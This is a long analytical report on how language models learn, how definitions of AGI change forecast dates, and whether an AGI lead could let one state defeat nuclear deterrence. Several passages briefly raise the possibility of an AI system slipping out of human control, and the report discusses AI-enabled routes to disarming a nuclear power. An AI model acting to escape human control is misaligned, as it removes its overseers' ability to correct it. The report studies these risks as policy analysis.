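### Prompts, notes and weights

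A language model can learn in three ways, which differ in how long the learning lasts. In the first, the model learns from the material in its prompt, such as a few worked examples or the record of a game, while its weights stay the same. This learning is fast and needs no engineer, but it ends with the conversation and is limited by how much text the model can handle at once.

Notes last longer because the system saves text or programs outside the model and reads them again later. With the Standard harness, Astra recorded positions in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added programs for combat and for moving guards as the game introduced them. Notes work well for facts and procedures that can be put into words or code. The system must still choose what to write down and find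 the right note when it needs it, and the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% gives some idea of how much can go wrong even within one short game.

The third way is to change the model's weights by further training. What the model learns is then available in every conversation, without notes, and can include skills that are hard to put into words. But training on something new can damage what the model already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

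A network with just two weights, a and b, shows why it happens. Let its output be

a × (first input) + b × (second input).

A simple network with two inputs multiplies the first by a weight a and the second by a weight b, then adds the results. It has learned to answer 10 when both inputs are 1, using a = 5 and b = 5. It is then trained on a new task, which is to answer 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training changes only the weights that contributed to the error, so a falls to 0 and b stays at 5. The network now does the new task perfectly but answers 5 on the old one. Weights of a = 0 and b = 10 would have solved both tasks, but the network lost the old skill because training on the new examples didn't measure errors on the old task. The same thing can happen in a large model because many skills share its billions of weights.

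One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which in the small network would lead to a = 0 and b = 10. The developer has to keep enough of the old data and pay for longer training. Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an adapter that keeps updating could serve as long-term memory. Removing the adapter restores the old model, but an active adapter can still change answers on old tasks. If a company trains a separate adapter for each job, what the system learns in one job doesn't automatically help it in the next.

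People disagree about whether notes and long prompts are good enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call them "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength to hide a weakness, and argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who prefers a performance-based definition could answer that an employer cares only whether the system does better in its fourth week than in its first. That is a fair reply, and a trial in a real job could test whether the system improves. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this because its games are too short. People spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt, and a month of full-time work is more than 1,300 times as long.

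### Using a skill somewhere else

Transfer is harder to measure than fast learning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models reason well only in domains that their training covered thoroughly and where a computer can check the answers, while human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. If so, gains in mathematics and programming needn't carry over to diplomacy or management. But the paper overstates the contrast with people, since a good surgeon may also reason badly about contract law until she has studied some.

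GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on simple games, even though OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its score on the public games almost tripled after OpenAI changed two settings, so memory problems explain much of the apparent failure to transfer. The success of Astra, a different model, doesn't prove that transfer occurred, because its training may have differed from Sol's in many ways, including how many games it contained.

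To isolate transfer, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another, for just as long, on unrelated material, then test both in a third domain such as law. Suppose the original model scored 40% on legal problems, the copy trained on mathematics scores 46%, and the other copy scores 44%. Only two points of the mathematics copy's six-point gain can be attributed to mathematics, because the other four came from extra training of any kind. If the mathematics copy instead scored below 40%, it would have lost some of its ability to solve legal problems.

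ARC-AGI-3 was not built to test whether systems can learn and transfer across domains. Its designers wanted each game to be new, so they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. This makes it harder to succeed by practising on other games, but it also removes most of the overlap that a good learner could use. Each game has its own score, and the total doesn't measure whether playing the first nine games made the tenth easier.

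The games could still be part of a test of both transfer and lasting memory. Researchers could give a model a series of related games, let it keep its notes or update its weights, and compare it with a fresh copy on the last game. If the fresh copy needed 100 moves to finish and the experienced one needed 60, experience would have reduced the number of moves by 40%. Researchers could retest the experienced model on the first game a month later to see what it had forgotten.

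Astra has met one part of the learning-based definition, because it can figure out how a small, fixed world works without an explanation. Neither its results nor GPT-5's scores show a system using what it learned in one job to learn an unfamiliar one over several months. The first convincing evidence of that would probably come from a workplace rather than a puzzle.

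## How the definition of AGI changes the forecast date

Two people can agree about everything AI will be able to do over the next thirty years and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they define it differently. Different definitions explain much of the spread between published timelines, but not all of it, since people who answer an identical question also disagree by decades.

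### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in METR's *AGI*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People often shorten this to "most economically valuable work", which drops two conditions. A system that needs a person to step in every few hours isn't highly autonomous, and one that only matches human workers doesn't outperform them. "Most" is also vague. If desk work makes up more than half of the total value, a system could qualify without doing any physical work.

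Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, from 2023, has five levels instead of one threshold. An "Emerging" AGI matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms every skilled person. The three levels in between start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. "Levels of AGI" classifies the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging", so AGI has already arrived by the lowest level. A forecast date based on the framework is ambiguous unless the forecaster names a level.

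According to press reports in December 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that, but profit is a poor measure of ability. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that only writes software, or nothing from a true AGI that it gave away. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. A narrow but lucrative product would be less likely to satisfy the panel, but its members would first have to agree on what counts as AGI.

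Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI. The weak version requires one system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer questions that depend on common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam, and explore all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The general version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a model car. The weak version is closer to a learning-based definition in one respect, because it limits how much practice the system may have. Sarma and colleagues consider the site's criteria easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI.

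A precise definition of AGI can produce silly results. For example, an AI might transform the economy and still not qualify because a patient judge could tell it from a person. The forecasting team Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test and, to avoid this problem, told its members to apply the definition "in spirit", but each forecaster then has to decide what that means.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing expert panel, uses one of the most detailed definitions. The institute asked the panel about a commercially available system that outperforms "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It is compared with people's performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't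 rise if AI helps workers improve. A footnote to the post containing this definition describes AGI differently, as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which demands higher quality but not success in every occupation.

| Definition | Does physical work count? | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, as part of "most" valuable work | No stated test |
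| DeepMind's levels | No | Comparison with skilled adults, at a chosen level |
| Reported profit threshold | Only if it earns money | Company accounts |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, assembling a model car | A published list of tests |
| LEAP | No | Agreement by more than half the panel |
| HLMI | Yes, every task | No stated test |

LEAP's median of 2050 is therefore the date of an expected vote. The panel might take years to recognise an AGI, or recognise one too soon. Predictions about votes are also easy to misread, as the institute found with an earlier question about scenarios for AI progress. It revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is not the scenario's probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks a scenario is 10% likely, that 60% of the panel would choose it if it happened, and that 20%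 would choose it even if it didn't. The forecaster should then predict an average share of

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 24%,

which is more than twice the probability. The AGI question is better because it asks for the probability of a majority, but the majority's judgement still stands in for the event.

### A gap of 69 years that nobody has explained

The largest known effect of wording comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The 50% date was 2047 for HLMI, defined as machines being able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than people. It was 2116 for full automation of labour, defined as machines being able to do so in every occupation. In both cases, respondents were told to consider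 whether this was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

These are nearly the same event. An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. If HLMI guarantees full automation, then for any year

P(full automation by that year) ≥ P(HLMI by that year),

and full automation should have the earlier date or the same one. The survey found the reverse, by 69 years. No individual need have contradicted themselves, because different respondents answered the two questions. But the two groups can't both be right unless an occupation involves a great deal more than its tasks.

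Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers, though they point to differences in how they were asked. The survey told only people asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about full automation had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that might be among the last to go. That exercise probably matters more than the instruction about science, because someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts could check this by putting the same exercise before the HLMI question for a random half of respondents.

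The gap has appeared in every edition. It was 75 years in 2016 and over a century in 2022, and it fell to 56 years in the edition published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the survey team still found its size hard to explain. The gap also varies with the probability chosen. Adamczewski, who recalculated the 2023 curves, put it at 20 years for a 20% chance and more than 700 years for an 80% chance. He also found that people quote the HLMI date far more often than the other, so readers who see only the headlines usually get the earlier date.

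The 2023 survey showed that the form of the question shifts answers even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues put the effect at 10 to 15 years, and it is 17 years in Grace and colleagues' combined estimates for HLMI. Adamczewski's figures for full automation show a smaller difference at the low end, where the median respondent gave a 10% chance within 40 years in one form of the question and within 50 years in the other.

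Definitions also change when people repeat a forecast. In their chapter on definitions, Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI as machines able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The researchers who gave the 2047 date were answering a question with a much more demanding definition. Anyone who applies 2047 to the easier definition will think these researchers expect slower progress than they do.

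### Capability, deployment and transformation

A precise definition can still leave it unclear which event the forecaster is dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- Capability existence is when the first system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment is when people have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
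- Societal transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast transformation. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, because they are forecasting different stages. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, which shows why a date for one stage can't be used for another. The length of that delay is a poor guide to AI, though, since software spreads faster and a sufficiently capable AI might help firms adopt it.

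People who expect rapid advances in AI capabilities can still expect slow economic change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median member of every group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect about 2% over the medium term. Growth of 2.5% would be an improvement, but it is far below the 10% world growth that METR lists among the economic definitions of AGI. So a person could expect AGI before 2030 under the charter's definition, but not for decades, if ever, under the growth definition.

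The definitions refer to different stages in an AI system's development and use. HLMI and the charter's definition are based on what a system can do. LEAP's definition requires a commercial product, so it would exclude even a very capable system that a company kept to itself. A profit threshold also depends on customers. The capability date matters most to a government worried about an AI that can attack computer networks, because the danger could begin before release. A ministry planning unemployment benefits can wait for signs that AI is being deployed.

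Some AI rules use a fourth kind of threshold, the amount of computing power a company uses to train a system. Officials can observe this more easily than the system's ability. Sarma and colleagues think it is too crude to define AGI, because the same computing power can produce systems of very different ability, and companies can stay just under a limit.

### One forecaster with four dates

Take an invented forecaster with fixed beliefs, and ignore the uncertainty around each:

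- The leading AI company will first make $100 billion a year in profit in 2029, mostly by selling programming and office tools.
- Desk work accounts for 70% of the value of all work, and physical work for 30%. In 2030, the best laboratory system will outperform people, unaided, at 70% of desk work and 5% of physical work.
- In 2037, a laboratory system will meet LEAP's standard of quality in the last desk occupation. Lowering the price and releasing it will take two more years.
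- In 2060, machines will master the last physical task at a lower cost than people.

For the charter's definition, the share of valuable work in 2030 is

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.505,

which is just over half. The forecaster's dates are then:

| Definition | Date |
|---|---|
| Reported profit threshold | 2029 |
| OpenAI's charter | 2030 |
| LEAP | 2039 |
| HLMI | 2060 |

The forecaster's dates span 31 years, even though their views about AI are the same throughout. A newspaper that interviewed them twice, using the HLMI definition first and the charter's definition second, could wrongly report that a leading expert now expected AGI three decades sooner.

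Small choices within a definition can also change the date. If desk work were 60% of the value of all work, the share in 2030 would be 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.44, which is less than half. The charter's date would then move later, even though the forecaster expects the same machines. The order of the dates could change too. If competition kept AI cheap, profits of $100 billion might come long after a system that met the charter.

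### Whether a learning-based definition makes timelines less credible

All the dates in the example depend on what a system can do. Someone who requires an AGI to learn unfamiliar jobs might conclude that published timelines are little help in predicting when it will arrive. They might argue that the trends behind those timelines measure performance, which can rise without any improvement in general learning, and that there is no agreed test of learning to settle whether the forecast came true.

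The trends in METR's time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue measure what systems do, not how efficiently they learned to do it. ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games, is a partial exception, but its results span only a few months and involve tasks that take minutes.

Performance can also rise without general learning, for example if engineers train one system separately on each of 1,000 occupations. Performance is still useful evidence, because separate training would produce slow progress in occupations with few records to train on. If AI improved quickly in those occupations too, transfer from other work would be a likely explanation. Forecasters would learn more from scores broken down by the amount of available training data than from another overall average.

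Nobody can score a forecast of learning-based AGI because there is no agreed test for it. Specifying a workplace trial in advance could fix this weakness. Until then, a forecast may still be correct, but forecasters have less reason to be careful.

Together these points justify a wider range of dates, not necessarily a later one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a system will meet LEAP's definition by 2035. If that happens, let c be the chance that some system can also learn unfamiliar jobs. If it doesn't, assume a 5% chance that such a learner exists anyway. The chance of learning-based AGI by 2035 is

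0.60 × c + 0.40 × 0.05.

The answer is 20% if c is 30%, and rises to 56% if c is 90%. Nobody has measured c, so better data on time horizons would do little to narrow this range. Learning-based AGI could come first if researchers built a system that could learn any job within months but hadn't yet learned many.

One reply is that a system's performance may matter regardless of how the system acquired it. A worker replaced by a system trained for that job is no better off because the system can't learn other jobs. Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI may be dangerous in hacking, biology or persuasion before it meets any definition of AGI, and AI companies have written safety rules around such specific abilities. This reply is strong for anyone concerned about one particular harm, but weaker for a war or an unfamiliar crisis, where the system has to cope with conditions its developers never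 trained it for.

The other reply is that AI that can do research may invent whatever is missing, which would make c high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes from public evidence that the leading companies are close to handing over to AI all "work execution" in AI research, such as writing code and preparing training data. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. On a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy), Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its research work is at level 3 (AI "collaborates") or higher.

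These figures make the reply more plausible than it was a year earlier, but they come from the companies themselves and measure how much work AI does. If lasting learning needs a new idea, the important number is how often AI proposes one that works, which neither company's figure measures.

### What to do with "AGI 2027"

A prediction of "AGI 2027" is hard to judge unless it defines AGI. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported thought AGI already existed, so by their reading the prediction has come true. By LEAP's definition it is very unlikely, since the median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. At the end of 2027, the forecaster and a critic could still disagree about whether an impressive new system that fails at some jobs counts as AGI.

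Even a little detail in the definition narrows what a forecast could mean. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement to the United States government in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of models that would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. People could still disagree about which fields count and who should judge. But a system that could only handle routine office work would not meet Amodei's description, though it might count as "AGI" if the term were left undefined.

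An undefined prediction isn't worthless if it comes from someone who has seen unreleased systems. The useful response is to ask what else should happen in the next few months if the prediction is right. More generally, a timeline deserves more trust when its author:

- says how good the system must be, how much it may cost, how much human help it may have, and whether physical work counts;
- says whether the date is for a laboratory system, a product or a change in society;
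- names a test, or the people who will decide;
- gives probabilities for several dates and for AGI never arriving, along with any conditions;
- makes nearer predictions from the same reasoning, so that others can find out early if it is wrong.

LEAP does well by these criteria. It sets limits on quality and cost, reports a spread of dates, and asks about time horizons at the end of the same year. Its main weakness is the vote. The company leaders' "two to five years" usually meets none of the criteria. A well-specified forecast can still be badly wrong, and LEAP's experts have underestimated recent progress, but clear terms make such errors possible to detect and harder for the forecaster to deny.

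### Disagreement under a single definition

Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement, and the 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how much would remain. Adamczewski reports the answers of people who had to say how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance:

| Event | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| Full automation of labour | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |

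Changing the event being forecast moves the median answer by 50 years. But even among people who answered the same HLMI question, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 43 years apart, and for full automation they are 180 years apart. Some of that spread may come from people reading the same words differently, so it is an upper limit on their disagreement about AI itself, but it is too large to attribute only to differences in definition.

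People also disagree on narrower questions, which leave less room for different readings. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could fully take over a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%. In the Cybernews poll, which gave everyone the same definition of AGI, 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it, while others thought it already existed.

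Sarma and colleagues conclude that people who share a definition and the same information still disagree substantially. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether larger versions of present systems will be enough, how fast the economy will adopt what they can do, and how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level. If AGI is defined by what systems can do in the laboratory, the first question matters most to the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether the next generation, trained at a cost of $10 billion or more, improves on tasks unlike anything in its training or only on familiar benchmarks.

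## The view that the first state to reach AGI gains a decisive advantage

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, researchers at RAND, sorted the ways AGI could affect national security into five problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented them to a subcommittee of the US Senate:

- AGI might suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not reply in kind.
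- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, for example by making it easier to find an enemy's forces or harder to hide one's own.
- It might teach people with no expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
- An AI system might slip out of human control and act independently.
- The race to build AGI might start a war, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to gain.

A decisive advantage, the strongest version of the wonder-weapon problem, is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons. Mitre treats a decisive weapon as only one possibility, and points out that in military history the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Other writers think AGI would be an exception.

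### The Gulf War comparison

*The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June 2024 as part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the best-known case for this view. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a country can make up for falling behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles with other strengths, but not for falling behind in superintelligence, because superintelligence would improve every kind of weapon. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than ten years.

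Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate the military advantage of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

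A short calculation shows how a few years could become decades. If AI makes military research s times as fast, and a rival reaches the same point L years later, the leader is ahead by

s × L

years of ordinary progress. A century of progress in a decade means that s is 10, so a two-year lead is worth 20 years, the low end of the gap in the Gulf War. A two-month lead is worth less than two years. To turn two months into 20 years, research would have to run 120 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner does think a lead of months could be decisive, but only if AI improves so abruptly that those months separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

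The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can defeat a large army. It is much weaker evidence that technology can give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Besides inventing its equipment, the coalition had spent decades building it and training people to use it.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If one country's military controlled it and no other country had an equivalent, he finds it hard to see how the others could defend themselves. He also worries that the lead would grow, since each generation of AI can help build the next.

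### Why the AI has to be general

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, not just as a new weapon. Because AI is software, a state with a system that can do research can copy it, run the copies at faster than human speed, and set each one to a different problem. A state can't do this with human experts, because a physicist takes decades to train and can't quickly become a cryptographer.

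Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person. If its owner makes 10,000 copies, together they do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that overall progress becomes only ten times as fast, which leaves a lot of room for delays. If 1,000 people did the work before, labour has grown 1,000-fold, so a tenfold speed-up means that progress rises only with the cube root of labour.

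A narrow AI would give its owner a much smaller advantage. Suppose a state builds a system that is superb at detecting submarines in sonar recordings but can do nothing else. A rival could respond with quieter submarines or decoys, or rely more on land-based missiles. To improve missile guidance as well, the first state would need new data and probably a new system. An AGI could work on sonar, guidance and factory design at the same time, and could start working on responses to the rival's countermeasures as soon as they appeared.

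Some evidence suggests that AI abilities improve together. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) observes that the most advanced models tend to get better at mathematics, programming and writing at about the same time. If this continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will reach many others first. But the paper also describes "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

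It is uncertain which of these describes military research. AI has improved most where data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers, but much of the data on submarines and warheads is secret, and tests are slow. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends on something close to learning-based AGI, or on a government willing to train AI separately in each secret field. A system that could do most office jobs would help a defence ministry, but it wouldn't necessarily put the country ahead in every kind of weapon.

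### A century of undersea science by 2040

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to show how badly faster science could upset military plans. They ask readers to suppose that by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The next ten years would then bring

10 × 10 = 100 years

of progress at the old rate. In 2040, the science would be where planners had expected it to be in 2130.

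The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. By the paper's calculation, before the last of them first deploys, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires, around 2080. The decades of sensor improvement its designers had prepared for would all have arrived by 2035.

The example would still hold with a speed-up of less than tenfold. If progress were three times as fast from 2030, the level expected in 2080 would arrive in about 2047. At twice the speed, it would arrive in 2055, when the submarine would still have about 25 years of service left.

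This argument depends on AI speeding up the whole research process, including the work done at sea. If building and testing prototypes takes up 20% of a normal project and AI can't shorten this, the project would be at most five times as fast, even if the thinking took no time. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the physical work takes up 10% or less. A hundred years of research might also fail to make submarines easy to find, if the physics doesn't allow it.

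Pruet and colleagues offer the example as a reason to prepare and avoid predicting dates. They report that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. They also show that experts disagree widely about AI's effect on science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI could slow science down if good predictions from a wrong theory encourage researchers to keep using that theory.

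Faster science would also help the side that is hiding. If both states had similar AI, one would develop quieter submarines while the other developed better sensors, and either could come out ahead. The example supports a decisive advantage only if one side has the speed-up and the other doesn't.

### Dominance and monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in other ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Their list of possible superweapons covers both:

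| Possible superweapon | What it would do | Level of advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon | Suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure | Subnuclear dominance |
| Exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices | Disable electronics | Subnuclear dominance |
| Next-generation drones | Overwhelm conventional forces | Subnuclear dominance |
| "Transparent ocean" | Reveal the position of missile submarines | Strategic monopoly |
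| Tracking of mobile launchers | Expose missiles that move around on land | Strategic monopoly |
| "Fog of war machine" | Confuse an enemy with elaborate deceptions | Strategic monopoly |
| Missile defence | Stop a retaliatory strike | Strategic monopoly |

Proponents of this view also cite "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can foresee today. Including them is reasonable for a technology meant to make discoveries, but they add little to the argument because nobody can estimate how likely they are.

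An article in Lawfare argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Military dominance below the nuclear level could still matter a great deal. Amodei doubts that a country would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm, even one that had a substantial chance of conquering it. A nuclear threat is more believable when a state's survival is at stake than when it is defending an ally or a remote province. An AI lead could therefore matter most to countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over places such as Taiwan. This part of the case for a decisive advantage is more plausible, because the leader doesn't have to find and destroy every nuclear weapon that could be used against it.

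### Four routes past nuclear deterrence

A strategic monopoly requires a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives one of the most detailed recent accounts of how a state might do this. Pimpale argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

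**Finding submarines.** Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, said in an interview with Rodriguez that submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal ships and aircraft. Pimpale thinks large numbers of satellites could still find them, using radar to detect the faint wakes that submarines sometimes leave on the surface and lasers to look below it. The radar works only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Both would give only occasional positions, and an attacker would need to know where every submarine was at the same moment, so underwater drones would have to follow each one after it was found.

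**Tracking mobile launchers.** Russia and China also move some of their missiles on land. These launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are, but they don't stay in one place. A launcher that travels at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 8 kilometres ten minutes after a satellite sees it, and within 50 kilometres after an hour. Near-constant surveillance would greatly shrink the search area, and Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to provide it. AI could also help by sorting real launchers from decoys in more images than people could examine.

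**Missile defence.** An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every enemy weapon, because it could intercept the few it missed. The obstacle has been cost. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. He then supposes that AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. But he forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

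Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket-launch companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the cost of building and operating the rockets. Some of this may be possible, because specialised parts often sell for far more than their materials cost. Pimpale leaves out robotics, which could reduce costs further.

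**Attacking command systems.** A state can't retaliate if its leaders don't know that an attack is under way or can't send the order to launch. Amodei suggests that AI might disable the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a warning system outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that the attacker could use to delay a warning or make officers doubt it. This route depends least on factories, since software costs almost nothing to copy, but it is the hardest to rely on, because the attacker can't test it against the real system without risking discovery.

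The routes would be more effective together than any one would be alone. Recall the state with 200 warheads, ten of which survive a surprise attack. If the attacker's missile defences stop each of the ten with 90% probability, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the attacker destroys 99%, only two survive, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The best argument for taking the danger seriously is that no part of the attack has to be perfect. But few governments would accept a 19% chance of losing a city. The calculation also assumes that the victim waits for the attack to land before firing and that each interception succeeds or fails independently. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is among those who reject the conclusion that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence.

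### A long enough lead

How long a lead a state would need to gain a decisive advantage depends on how AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with hypothetical numbered levels of capability. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival whose AI was at level 15, but not one whose AI was at level 29. If progress is fairly smooth, a state that reaches AGI a few months before its rival would have only slightly better AI at any given time.

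Pruet and colleagues give a reason why a small lead might still matter. In war, a move can look attractive until its consequences appear many steps later. If a trap closes after twelve steps, a planner that sees twelve steps ahead will avoid it, but one that sees only eleven will be caught. A planner with even this slight advantage could exploit it repeatedly. Better planning could win battles, but it is less clear how it would help find a hidden submarine.

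An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, could produce the larger gap. Both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. rely on this possibility to argue that AGI would lead to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a faster explosion would make people more likely to lose control of the AI. If they lost control, the state that built the AI would not have a decisive advantage either.

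### Secrets and factories

A state can keep its lead only if rivals can't steal its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the most capable states. A rival that copied a model's weights would have the leader's AI immediately, though it would still need enough chips to run the model. Rivals can also train their own models on a leading model's answers.

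Aschenbrenner agrees that this is a serious weakness. In June 2024 he warned that important AGI secrets would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because neither the thief nor the victim would want to disclose a theft. He therefore wants much tighter security, and his argument is partly about what the United States could achieve if it made that change.

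The leader must also turn its discoveries into weapons before a rival catches up. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, until the leader has millions of interceptors and billions of drones. If production doubled every six months, a two-year lead would allow a 16-fold increase, while a thousandfold increase would take five years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that robotics is advancing fast enough for such growth, at least in the near future. A lead of a year or two could therefore be long enough for a devastating cyberattack but too short to build the satellites, drones and interceptors needed to disarm a nuclear power.

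### Rivals who can see it coming

All of this assumes that other states do nothing while the leader prepares. Pimpale expects a threatened state to build more missiles and put its forces on higher alert, though he thinks the leader might be able to counter each new weapon for less than it cost. The threatened state could also try to slow the leader's AI down, but he thinks this would work only if it acted early.

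Hendrycks and colleagues think a strategic monopoly is possible but advise governments against attempting one. They point out that satellites could easily spot a huge government AI project and that rivals could attack it before it succeeded. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage, a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Preparations to disarm a nuclear power would be even harder to hide, because the leading state would have to launch thousands of satellites and interceptors over the states it meant to disarm.

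## The view that nuclear deterrence survives AGI

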